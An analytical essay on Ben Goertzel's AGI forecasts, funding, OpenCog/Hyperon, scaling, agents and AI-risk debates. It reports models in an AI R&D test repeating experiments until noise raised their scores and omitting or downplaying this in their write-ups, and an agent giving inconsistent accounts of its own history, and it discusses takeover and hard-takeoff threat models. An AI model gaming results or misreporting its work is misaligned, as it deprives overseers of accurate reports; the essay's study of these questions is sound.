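Many respondents did expect more funding to bring AGI sooner. Some thought massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to "making money and administration". One feared that it would lead to corruption and suppress dissenting opinions. Several recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national effort of the 1980s that had followed a single paradigm and failed. Another respondent thought that AGI would require successive generations of tools, each built with the last, and that even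 a crash programme could not skip any of them.

Many respondents also thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. This is closer to Goertzel's position than it looks, because he too wanted a small group of the right people. Several recommended giving modest sums to many groups with different approaches, which is nearly the same as the other version of his claim. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts were most sceptical of massive funding when it went to relatively few approaches.

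The magazine article about the survey, which Goertzel co-wrote, calls these doubts "very likely sincere" because the respondents were the people who stood to gain most from the money. This reasoning is persuasive. With only 21 respondents and two versions of the question, the size of the change in their dates is uncertain, but its direction fits poorly with Goertzel's argument.

### What people actually spent

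For most of his career, Goertzel had much less money than he asked for. Novamente began in 2001 as what he called a "spare-time background project". Customers such as the US National Institutes of Health paid for fairly simple pattern mining and language analysis, but none wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself. In 2010, OpenCog had nearly secured money to employ a handful of full-time staff for two years, and some graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using OpenCog to control robots. By 2013, the Hong Kong government was funding work on game characters, robots and dialogue.

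The table sets these efforts beside those of the companies that later dominated the field.

| Effort | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind | 1998–2001 | Up to 130 staff, about 45 of them on AGI research |
| Novamente | Early 2007 | Three full-time staff |
| OpenCog | 2010 | A handful of full-time staff |
| Goertzel's proposed budget | 2010 | 33 staff and $25 million over five years |
| SingularityNET | 2017 | $36 million from a token sale |
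| DeepMind | 2018 | A loss of about £470 million in one year |
| OpenAI | 2015 and 2019 | $1 billion in pledges from its founding donors, then $1 billion from Microsoft |
| Stargate | Announced in 2025 | $500 billion planned over four years |

Stargate, which is to build data centres for OpenAI, would cost an average of $125 billion a year. That is 25,000 times the annual budget Goertzel proposed in 2010, and slightly more than the sum used as an extreme in the AGI-09 survey.

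### The two times there was money

Two other cases in the table fit poorly with the funding explanation. Goertzel briefly had more AGI researchers at Webmind than he later asked for. In April 2001, he recalled that the money sometimes reached the bank a couple of hours before the payroll went out. The company also spent effort on software to predict financial markets, because the thinking machine could not bring in enough money to support itself.

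Even so, the engine's main problem at the end was technical. It ran "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach it". The team had written more than 750,000 lines of Java, and one engineer had just rewritten the most critical parts of its reasoning in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. Goertzel was optimistic that this would solve the speed problem. Another year of funding might have let the team find out, but even if the rewrite had worked, the system would only have been ready for its first lessons, and Goertzel had no experience of how long those would take.

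The other case is SingularityNET, which sold $36 million of a digital token named AGI in less than a minute in December 2017. FinSMEs (2017) carried a press release that put demand at $361 million. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

At the 2010 rate of $5 million a year, $36 million would have paid for the toddler project for seven years, ignoring inflation. No AGI toddler had appeared by the end of 2024. But this was not a clean test of the budget, because the money had other uses. In an interview with Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, Goertzel said the money was paying for the first versions of the company's marketplace, as well as for advanced AI and a smarter mind for the robot Sophia.

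Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that Goertzel still named lack of funding as a main obstacle less than three years after the sale. By then he also named a second, that existing computing infrastructure was badly suited to AGI. In 2010, he had believed the computers already available were enough.

### Could the computers of 2007 have done it?

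For language models, it is possible to put a number on the hardware problem. OpenAI used about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train its 2020 model GPT-3. The fastest supercomputer in the world in November 2007, IBM's BlueGene/L in California, managed about 4.78 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on the standard benchmark. The time needed is one divided by the other:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 4.78 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 21 years

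If someone had started the run that month, it would finish in the second half of 2028. In practice it would take longer, because training rarely keeps a machine as busy as the benchmark does. GPT-4 needed far more computation than GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have occupied BlueGene/L for some 1,300 years.

Money could have shortened the wait, since ten such machines would have needed about two years to train GPT-3, if engineers could have made them work together. But the builders would have had to know in advance that the result was worth ten of the world's best supercomputers. They would also have lacked the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, which eight researchers published in 2017. Laboratories learn what works from many failed training runs, and in 2007 each of those would have been ruinously expensive.

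By November 2012, the hardware obstacle was much smaller. Titan, then the fastest supercomputer, ran at 1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about 207 days at its benchmark speed. More money and interest between 2012 and 2020 might therefore have brought large language models forward by some years. Before 2012, the available hardware made this route nearly hopeless, regardless of effort.

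None of this counts directly against Goertzel's design, because he never proposed to train a huge network on the internet's text. OpenCog was supposed to need far less computing because it would use knowledge more cleverly. A method that needed a millionth of the operations would have trained on BlueGene/L in about 11 minutes. Goertzel's 2010 budget left at most $700,000 a year for hardware and the office together, so he evidently thought programmers were the scarce resource.

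Nobody has demonstrated such a saving, though, and Goertzel's own experience suggests that computing power constrained him too. Webmind's engine was too slow to teach, and OpenCog later scaled so poorly that its developers rebuilt it. In 2026, he told Shapira that his projects need "a lot more compute" and that researchers probably need many machines just to run the experiments that would improve basic learning algorithms. He still rejects the idea that scale is enough, because a larger computer does not make a foolish program intelligent. But if AGI needs scale as well as good algorithms, that undermines a plan based on 33 people and a modest server room.

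Blaming a lack of money and effort is also in tension with Kurzweil's forecast, which Goertzel now endorses. Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, some twenty times the speed of BlueGene/L. If AGI comes when computers approach the power of a brain, then a small company's computers were never likely to produce it in 2012 or 2016, and lack of effort was not the reason. If a good design could have run on those computers, Kurzweil was tracking the wrong quantity and was lucky. Goertzel can reply that faster computers make it easier to find a good design, but he would then be conceding that a team in 2007 faced a harder problem than a team does now.

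### Did society start trying only after ChatGPT?

Goertzel said in his defence in 2026 that people began really trying to build AGI only after ChatGPT. He told Shapira that trillion-dollar companies are now working on AGI and governments are making policy for it, though the United States still has no Manhattan Project for AGI. Shapira gave him a point for this and agreed that trying harder could have taken "a few years" off the timeline. The AGI-09 respondents had said roughly the same thing.

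Spending rose enormously after 2022, but DeepMind and OpenAI had the money, the staff and the stated goal of building AGI well before ChatGPT. DeepMind set out to build general intelligence when it started in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and by 2018 its annual loss was many times what Goertzel had wanted for five years. OpenAI took AGI as its purpose in 2015.

In 2020, Goertzel discounted such efforts because he thought Google and OpenAI were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends", as Mind Matters quotes him. He may have been right, but most of the money since ChatGPT has gone into the same kind of method, deep neural networks trained at great scale, and he counts that as really trying. He cannot consistently count the later work and exclude the earlier work for its method. If only work on suitable designs counts, society has hardly begun to try, and the ten years have not started.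 If any large effort aimed at AGI counts, they started by about 2015 and ran out by about 2025.

The amount of effort Goertzel's prediction assumes has also grown, from $5 million a year for a team he could name in 2010 to the work of an entire industry in 2026. If AGI arrived in 2029, after perhaps trillions of dollars of spending, that would not confirm that 33 people could have built an infant version of it by 2015.

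### How could anyone test the claim?

The 2010 budget is nearly good enough to serve as a test. It specifies the staff, their cost, the time they would need and the design. It also includes a fallback that is easier to check than AGI itself. Goertzel promised "amazing, clearly observable dramatic progress" within three to five years, even if the toddler took eight.

Goertzel's proposal does not define what would count as a toddler. Before the money arrived, he and the donor would have to agree on tasks that a two-year-old can do and existing software cannot, and ask people outside the project to judge them. The judges might show the system an unfamiliar toy and see whether it finds a use for the toy and remembers it a week later. The money would also have to stay with the 33 people. If the team failed after eight years, Goertzel could still blame bad luck, but he would have to lower his estimate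 for the next attempt.

Goertzel understood why no donor came forward. A rich person who asked the AI expert at a local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away, and one who read Kurzweil would see it predicted for 2029 and decide that it could wait until about 2025. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik did for space flight. But he needed money to build it, a situation he called a chicken-and-egg problem.

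ChatGPT turned out to be the Sputnik moment, and it came from a rival method. Funders poured money into language models after the models had impressed them, so the rise in spending was partly a result of progress as well as a cause of it. Greater effort therefore cannot explain all of the difference between the slow years before 2022 and the fast years since.

Money still clearly helped. Somebody had to pay for the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and no number of dedicated theorists could have replaced the computers. The AGI-09 respondents look too pessimistic about the value of money, at least for a method that improves with scale. They were closer to right about the concentration of resources. Goertzel complains to Shapira that the world is spending its resources on "multiple replicas of ChatGPT", while a friend who wants to put all of mathematics into a computer-checkable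 form and share it openly cannot pay for server time.

For the same reason, the years of heavy funding have not shown whether Goertzel's design works. Hyperon's developers spent the three years before the interview building infrastructure to run it at scale, and they are only now moving two decades of prototypes onto it. Goertzel does not expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, but he says he will probably reach AGI before them. Doing so with a small team would be the best evidence that the money he wanted in 2010 might have been enough, though the team would have used computers and language models that did not exist then.

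## Did progress come by the route AGI researchers proposed?

Mostly it did not. The systems that write software and prove theorems in 2026 grew out of large language models developed by Google, OpenAI and their rivals. Goertzel still sees these systems moving towards his design, because their makers have added memory stores, code interpreters and proof checkers to the language model. He has a point about the direction, but his own systems have not yet produced a measured result showing that the design works.

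### What the AGI researchers' own systems did

In early 2007, Novamente's engine controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world. Goertzel said the team was teaching the figure to play fetch and hiding objects to see whether it remembered that they still existed, an understanding the psychologist Jean Piaget called object permanence. The figure walked awkwardly, and the team had done little on language. Goertzel didn't report how often it passed the hiding test. The numbers in the published fetch experiment were the system's confidence in its own plan, and nobody compared the system with a simpler program.

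OpenCog carried the work into video games. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, quotes Goertzel on a virtual dog that had learned tricks and on a new two-year project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The project's virtual world copied Minecraft, a game in which everything is made of small blocks, so an agent could build a ladder, a tower or a statue without the programmers having to simulate sand or modelling clay. The team hoped to create a character in a commercial game that millions of players could teach, but no such game seems to have followed.

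Fifteen years later, GPT-6 Astra played the actual game of Minecraft for 141 hours in a test by the company Vals AI and got further than any earlier AI system. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that a monster blew up the chest holding Astra's best equipment, and that Astra then did almost nothing but grow potatoes for hours. Astra played poorly there, but it is a general model, and Minecraft is a much richer game than OpenCog's.

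The most famous machine Goertzel worked on was the robot Sophia. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, wrote that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. Goertzel says in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that he took great pains to explain that the robot was less aware than it looked, but that many people misunderstood anyway. This doesn't really answer LeCun, whose complaint was about the impression Sophia gave. Sophia's public appearances are no evidence for or against the design, because an audience could not tell which lines were scripted.

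Hyperon, the rebuilt OpenCog, has so far reported progress mainly on infrastructure. In late 2025 the ASI Alliance announced extremely fast and scalable versions of Hyperon's knowledge store and programming language. This was worth doing because slowness had crippled Webmind and OpenCog, but it does not show what the system can reason about. In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel says the wider AGI community has produced no "amazing product use cases", and that five years earlier its conferences had almost no practical demonstrations. By the time of the interview there were small ones, such as a robot steered by uncertain logic and a reasoning engine that proposed hypotheses in biology.

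### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw, which appeared in 2026, is the first Hyperon system that an ordinary person can chat with. It imitates OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs continuously and does tasks online. The developers' guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* describes a control loop of only about 200 lines of MeTTa, three tiers of memory, and separate reasoning engines. An ordinary language model handles the conversation.

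Goertzel's best evidence is a long exchange with an OmegaClaw agent called Max. He had written a mathematical paper, with help from several language models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent machine. Max objected that one theorem assumed a machine could detect its own dishonesty, when a machine that keeps its beliefs in separate compartments may never detect that two of them conflict. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about compulsory audits that compare beliefs across compartments.

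The objection was good, but the language model inside Max might have made it without Hyperon, and Goertzel did not test this by giving the model the same paper without Hyperon. Max's account of its own past is also unreliable. It first reported that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but later said the colleague had caught two out of seven, and it used the second figure to estimate a quantity in the new theorem. Goertzel's subtitle describes the agent as reprogramming itself, but when he asked a few days later, Max said the new audits were not yet running in its main loop.

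Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw has better memory and reasoning than OpenClaw-type agents, though this does not necessarily show up on benchmarks. He pointed out that ChatGPT wasn't top of the benchmarks at its release either. That is true, but members of the public could see within minutes what ChatGPT was good for. OmegaClaw has sometimes rewritten its own code so badly that it stopped working, and it now tests changes on a copy of itself first.

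After the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel admitted in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that his team did not yet have a set of tests for such systems. He then sketched a sensible plan to add one mechanism at a time, compare the new version with the old under the same conditions, and test mechanisms separately and together to see whether they help each other. He also listed evidence that would not be enough, including "one impressive demonstration", so the conversation with Max does not meet his standard.

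His plan also revises his earlier argument that an unfinished OpenCog might do nothing impressive because, under his theory of cognitive synergy, its parts would be powerful only in combination. He now argues that a good component should improve many measurements even before the others are in place, and that sudden jumps may come later. This makes the design much easier to test, but it also makes the thin record since 2007 harder to excuse, because the team had finished several components and should have been able to show what each one added.

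Researchers may be able to run the tests fairly soon with help from language models, the rival technology. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that he had used them to make about ten test programs before breakfast, each of which would once have taken him half a day. Many people he met at the 2026 conference were telling their agents to read his papers and turn them into a working AGI. He doubts that combining dozens of untested mechanisms at once will work, because each needs a lot of adjustment before it is useful at scale.

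### Scaling and the bitter lesson

A language model starts as a network of random numbers. Training shows it a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely, trillions of times over. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error falls very regularly as the computing used for training, C, grows:

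error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29 per cent. Even these modest reductions can bring abilities that nobody programmed, because predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but about 117 times as many adjustable numbers, and given a few examples, it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Laboratories later added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let models reason at length before answering, both of which also use a great deal of computing.

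Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), had described the pattern in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power eventually did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had to keep relearning it.

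The lesson is awkward for OpenCog, whose designers had worked out by hand how a mind should reason and direct its attention. Goertzel told Shapira that most of his colleagues already knew it. He accepts what he calls the weak form, that human-level AI needs computing power on roughly the brain's scale, but rejects the strong form, that scale alone is enough.

Goertzel seems to have taken scale seriously early on. In the Hyperon overview he wrote with colleagues, he recalls that his pattern-recognition programs of the early 1990s came to nothing, and that he wondered whether the approach was wrong or the programs were just too small. He turned to the internet because it offered more machines. Yet in 2010 he asked for only a modest hardware budget and a few dozen people, so he evidently expected scale to matter much less than it did.

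He is right that not just any method would do, though Sutton's essay did not claim otherwise. The transformer was a new idea too, and it helped partly because its calculations run well on thousands of processors at once. Goertzel had expected useful algorithms to make scaling largely unnecessary, but the ones that proved useful made it easier.

### How much of an agent is the model?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes either an answer or a command, such as an instruction to run code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. If the command runs a proof checker, the result lists any errors in the proof, and the model tries again.

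Goertzel reads this as the kind of integrative design he has long proposed, which combines several methods in one system. His favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about 600,000 lines of which leaked in 2026. He told Shapira that they contained all sorts of "neural-symbolic hackery". But the number of lines is little evidence of where the intelligence is, as OmegaClaw's own 200-line loop shows. Claude Code's lines could not write a program without the model, which could still write one on its own, though a person would have to copy the program into a file and run it.

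Changing one part of a system at a time shows more clearly what that part contributes. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, when working alone and 91.9 when it could divide the work among subagents. Using subagents therefore cut failures by more than a quarter. However, the subagents were also language models, so the result gives little support for combining different methods.

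The surrounding software matters far more in the games of ARC-AGI-3. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled once the software kept the model's private reasoning and compressed old material instead of deleting it. Together with ARC Prize's best scores for Astra, this gives a rough version of the comparison that Goertzel wants to run on his own systems:

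| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing only the setup adds 25 points to Sol's score, and changing only the model adds 49. Changing both adds 87, about 12 more than the two separate gains combined, which is roughly what Goertzel means by synergy. The split between setup and model varies, since the setup alone added at least 79 points at one of Astra's lower levels of reasoning effort. The two models also may not have played exactly the same games.

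However, the improvement came from a better record of the model's own thoughts, without a logic engine or a second way of learning. CogPrime was designed to have several learning methods that help one another, whereas in today's agents one very large model does nearly all the learning and calls tools that are mostly conventional programs. Even the proof checker was not essential to the Navier–Stokes result, since OpenAI's agents found the proof before Astra translated it into Lean.

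Goertzel told Digital Disruption that most AGI researchers expect a combination of language models and other components, and that the open question is whether the language model will be 80 per cent of it or 20. Nobody can measure that share exactly when the parts depend on each other, but the agents of 2026 look much closer to 80. In his own plan, the language model is a "knowledge oracle" for a different central system. He was right that a language model alone would need memory and outside checks, but so far developers have added these to the language model rather than to the kind of central system he planned.

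### Learning without forgetting

Goertzel argues for a different centre because, he says, language models lack certain abilities. The most important is continual learning. A company trains a model, freezes it, and sells that version until the next one is ready, whereas a brain keeps changing as it works. Companies freeze their models partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new.

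A network with two adjustable numbers is enough to show why. Suppose its answer is a·x + b·y, and it has learned a = 1 and b = 1, so it correctly answers 2 when x and y are both 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Only *a* affects this answer, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network now answers the old question with 4 instead of 2. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would get both answers right, but training on the new question alone doesn't change *b*.

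Training a model on old material alongside new material reduces forgetting. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, found that a model trained on new knowledge for use as a company's internal assistant got worse at behaviour it had learned before. The model recovered that behaviour after Lu trained it on its own answers, which a teacher model scored step by step. Forgetting can therefore be partly reduced in standard networks, but the recovery came from a separate round of training, not from the assistant learning as it worked.

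Goertzel wants to replace backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, with predictive coding. Each part of the network could then adjust separately, so the system could keep learning while in use. He concedes that nobody has made this work at a huge scale.

The evidence on learning from practice mostly supports Goertzel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models played an obscure card-based adventure game up to 30 times, with the rulebook and their own notes. None clearly improved. Newer models started with higher scores than models from a year earlier but learned no better from experience, and running them inside Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's similar tool, made no significant difference. The models also tried few of the possible card decks, even though the first four-fifths of the games didn't count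 towards the score.

Those were the models of the first half of 2026, and Astra has since learned unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than most people who completed them. More recently, SnipVote, an AI-written digest of research, reported in November 2026 that an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol nearly doubled its share of correct answers on the AstronautBench test, but that up to 41 per cent of those correct answers were not supported by the evidence it cited. If so, some of what looked like learning was guesswork or prior knowledge.

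### Memory and grounding

Long-term memory looks less like a fundamental obstacle than it did. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that by spring 2026 Hermes Agent, a competitor of OpenClaw, could remember earlier work and turn successful behaviour into reusable skills. OmegaClaw's memory store may be better organised, but persistent memory alone no longer makes it unusual.

Storing experience is easier than using it well. In Epoch AI's card game, the models' own notes barely helped them. Written advice from an experienced player helped them complete between two and three and a half more objectives out of 21, and a more detailed guide later helped them further. The models were apparently much better at following good advice than at writing it.

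Grounding, in Goertzel's sense, means tying a system's statements to reality. Language models are bad at this by themselves, which is one reason they make things up. As Goertzel says, a code interpreter or proof checker helps a great deal in programming and mathematics because it rejects code or proofs that fail, but it doesn't ensure that the model reports the results honestly.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a higher score, even though their own records indicated that this would inflate the result. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

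### Creativity

That experiment, run by Epoch AI, mainly tested originality. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The target was a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. It seems to have used known techniques. Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent, which is no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper also fell short of its result, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to find.

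A similar experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors, who judged the results, rejected both attempts. According to AI as Normal Technology, the agents lacked creativity and judgment, among other things.

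These tests are hard and slightly unfair. They compare a few machine attempts with human ideas that were good enough to write up, and leave out the many human ideas that failed in the same months. Three papers are also a small sample.

Language models look much stronger in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the same Claude Fable 5, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Two Millennium problems followed in the autumn. People supplied some of the strategy, but these results are hard to describe as shallow recombination, which is what Goertzel says language models do. A mathematician or a model can quickly check whether a proposed counterexample works, whereas testing an idea for training AI may take days of expensive experiments with noisy results. The models may be at least as weak at judging which ideas are worth testing as they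 are at having them.

The source of research ideas inside the companies is also changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every central idea in their work.

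AI can speed up research substantially without being original. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a finding by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Suppose half of a project is engineering and agents do that half ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast even if people still come up with every idea. Further speedup would soon depend on the other half.

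Goertzel told Shapira that nobody in the industry is trying to solve creativity, because companies can make plenty of money without it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the millions of dollars OpenAI spent on computing for Navier–Stokes. It better describes which architectures the companies are willing to try.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

The AGI researchers influenced the successful companies more through people than through designs. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind, then wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

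DeepMind adopted the AGI community's goal and some of its theory. The Legg-Hutter measure gives an agent a higher score for doing well in many environments, and DeepMind's first famous program learned to play dozens of Atari video games with one learning method. But that program was a neural network trained by rewards, with no obvious influence from Novamente. DeepMind later merged with Google Brain, whose researchers had helped to invent the transformer. The AGI community also influenced OpenAI indirectly, since its founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI alone.

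No one can know how much of this depended on the AGI community. Hassabis had his own ambitions, and Legg might have taken up the subject without Webmind. Still, Goertzel gave Legg a job where working on general intelligence was normal, at a time when most of the field thought it disreputable. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that if he had to bet on a big company to reach AGI, it would probably be DeepMind, because its leaders understand the problem.

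### Right about the date, wrong about the method

If human-level AGI arrives in 2029 and consists mostly of a very large language model, Goertzel's current predicted date would be right, but his design would have had little to do with it. Whether he should get credit depends on what he based the date on.

A forecaster can have good reason to be confident about a date without knowing the method. If five independent approaches each have a 15 per cent chance of producing AGI by 2029, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent, even though any particular approach will probably fail. Kurzweil's forecast was of this kind, since he expected faster computers to let people try many sorts of software. Goertzel told Shapira that either scaling or integration would fit that view, and that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI would gain its abilities. If AGI does arrive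 by 2029, Kurzweil would therefore deserve most of the credit for the forecast, and Goertzel some for adopting the date and keeping to it.

In 2007, Goertzel expected AGI by 2012 or 2020 because he thought he had a sound design and had written 40 per cent of it. If a language model had reached human level in 2020, his date would have been right by luck, since his design would have played no part.

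In 2007, a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within a generation would have done better to listen to Goertzel than to the colleagues who thought him a crank. But an investor who relied on him to choose which project to fund would have done badly, because that choice depended on which method would work.

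## Why does Goertzel want AGI sooner, and who disagrees?

Goertzel wants AGI soon because he thinks it could save many lives, and because he doubts that people can manage their other dangerous inventions without it. His main opponents agree about the benefits, but some expect superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone, and others fear enormous damage unless its developers take more time.

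Goertzel told Shapira that he came across the ideas of smarter-than-human machines and a cure for ageing as a child in the early 1970s, in a second-hand copy of *The Prometheus Project*. Its author, the physicist Gerald Feinberg, predicted both within a few decades. Curiosity drove Goertzel's early research, but he later came to think that AGI might be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself.

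### What does a year's delay cost?

Goertzel set out his case in an October 2010 essay, which was reposted by IEET, an institute for technology and ethics. Commenters on his blog had told him that building AGI without proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. He replied that avoiding AGI because of speculative fears was more like "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and greatly lengthen life. He also wrote that nanotechnology, biotechnology and even narrow AI could each wipe out humanity, and that AGI might be the best protection against people who misuse them.

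About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance that AGI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The dangers of a world without AGI raise that threshold. Shapira suggested that an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 without AGI might justify a desperate gamble on building it, while a 10 per cent chance would favour caution. At a constant rate, these risks are about 2.2 and 0.14 per cent a year. Even if AGI would remove all of this danger, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made AGI about 3 percentage points safer in the first case, or 0.9 in the second.

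Goertzel would not choose between the two. He jokingly put his probability of doom at π per cent. He said he had no rational way to estimate the danger without AGI, but thought it was not tiny because nuclear weapons exist. He added that an estimate would not change what he does. Such an estimate should matter to anyone he hopes to persuade, because his argument that delay is dangerous depends on it.

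Goertzel also has to show that waiting would not make AGI much safer. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he argues that fear could make matters worse by driving development underground to the least scrupulous people or by handing control to a small elite.

### Speeding everyone up

Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time every researcher needs for the next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, because it would help groups like his as well as big companies and the Chinese government, and because he expected to reach AGI first anyway.

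If his group needed three years and its closest rival four, the dial would cut these to eighteen months and two years. His group would still win, but its lead would shrink from a year to six months, and governments would have half as long to prepare. If a rival is ahead, the dial would only make the outcome he fears happen sooner.

Goertzel says he is closer to "d/acc" than to "e/acc", the movement for speeding up technology in general. The *d* can stand for decentralised, democratic or defensive. He accepts that some ways of hurrying AGI would be harmful, and that decentralised projects can be bad too.

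### AGI without a single owner

Goertzel worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use roughly human-level machines for their own ends. He would rather have many groups do this than have the leaders of the United States, China and Russia each control an AGI in an arms race. He considers the idea of a benevolent world government setting the pace pleasant science fiction.

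In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel admits that decentralisation is not automatically safe. He lists seven conditions that determine whether it helps, and says how he expects Hyperon, running on his alliance's blockchain, to meet each one.

| Condition | Question | What he expects from Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need huge data centres that governments can monitor? | No, it will run on scattered, ordinary computers |
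| Observability | Can people tell what an AGI is doing? | They can read its chains of reasoning |
| Takeoff | Is self-improvement gradual or sudden? | Unknown, but people can follow each change |
| Forkability | Can someone run a separate copy for their own purposes? | They can copy the code but not the living network |
| Lead-scaling | Does the network stay ahead of breakaway copies? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster |
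| Offence and defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many participants can spot and repair damage |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | They share control under constitutional limits |

Copying is the hardest problem for an open project, since anyone can download open code and remove its safeguards. Goertzel argues that a copy would lose the network's shared, constantly updated knowledge and soon fall behind. He concedes that this might not be enough, because a group of terrorists might need an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a devastating bioweapon, and a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. He also has no proven way to stop the richest participants from taking over the network's governance.

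Suppose three companies have AGI and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 14 per cent. If a thousand groups have AGI and each is fifty times safer, with a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 63 per cent. Having a thousand groups is still better if the danger is that one of them seizes power, because the other 999 can resist, but it is worse if the danger is a virus that nobody can take back once it is released.

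Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, also regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, but says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has believed for many years that a single model could pose such a risk.

### The "Scary Idea"

Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to urge its staff to stop, or at least think much harder about safety. He was also developing a programming language for building AGI himself. His organisation, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), helped fund the start of OpenCog in 2008 and gave Goertzel the title of director of research.

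By 2010 they had drifted apart, and Goertzel attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design for making it provably safe is highly likely to end the human race. He said he could not find a clear argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

- Very few of all possible minds would be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
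- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it, in a "hard takeoff".
- A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably friendly will probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, but has since argued that it is irrelevant because nobody will pick a mind at random. He thought human values were robust, since they have already changed a great deal over time. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He had no strong opinion on how such a takeoff would end.

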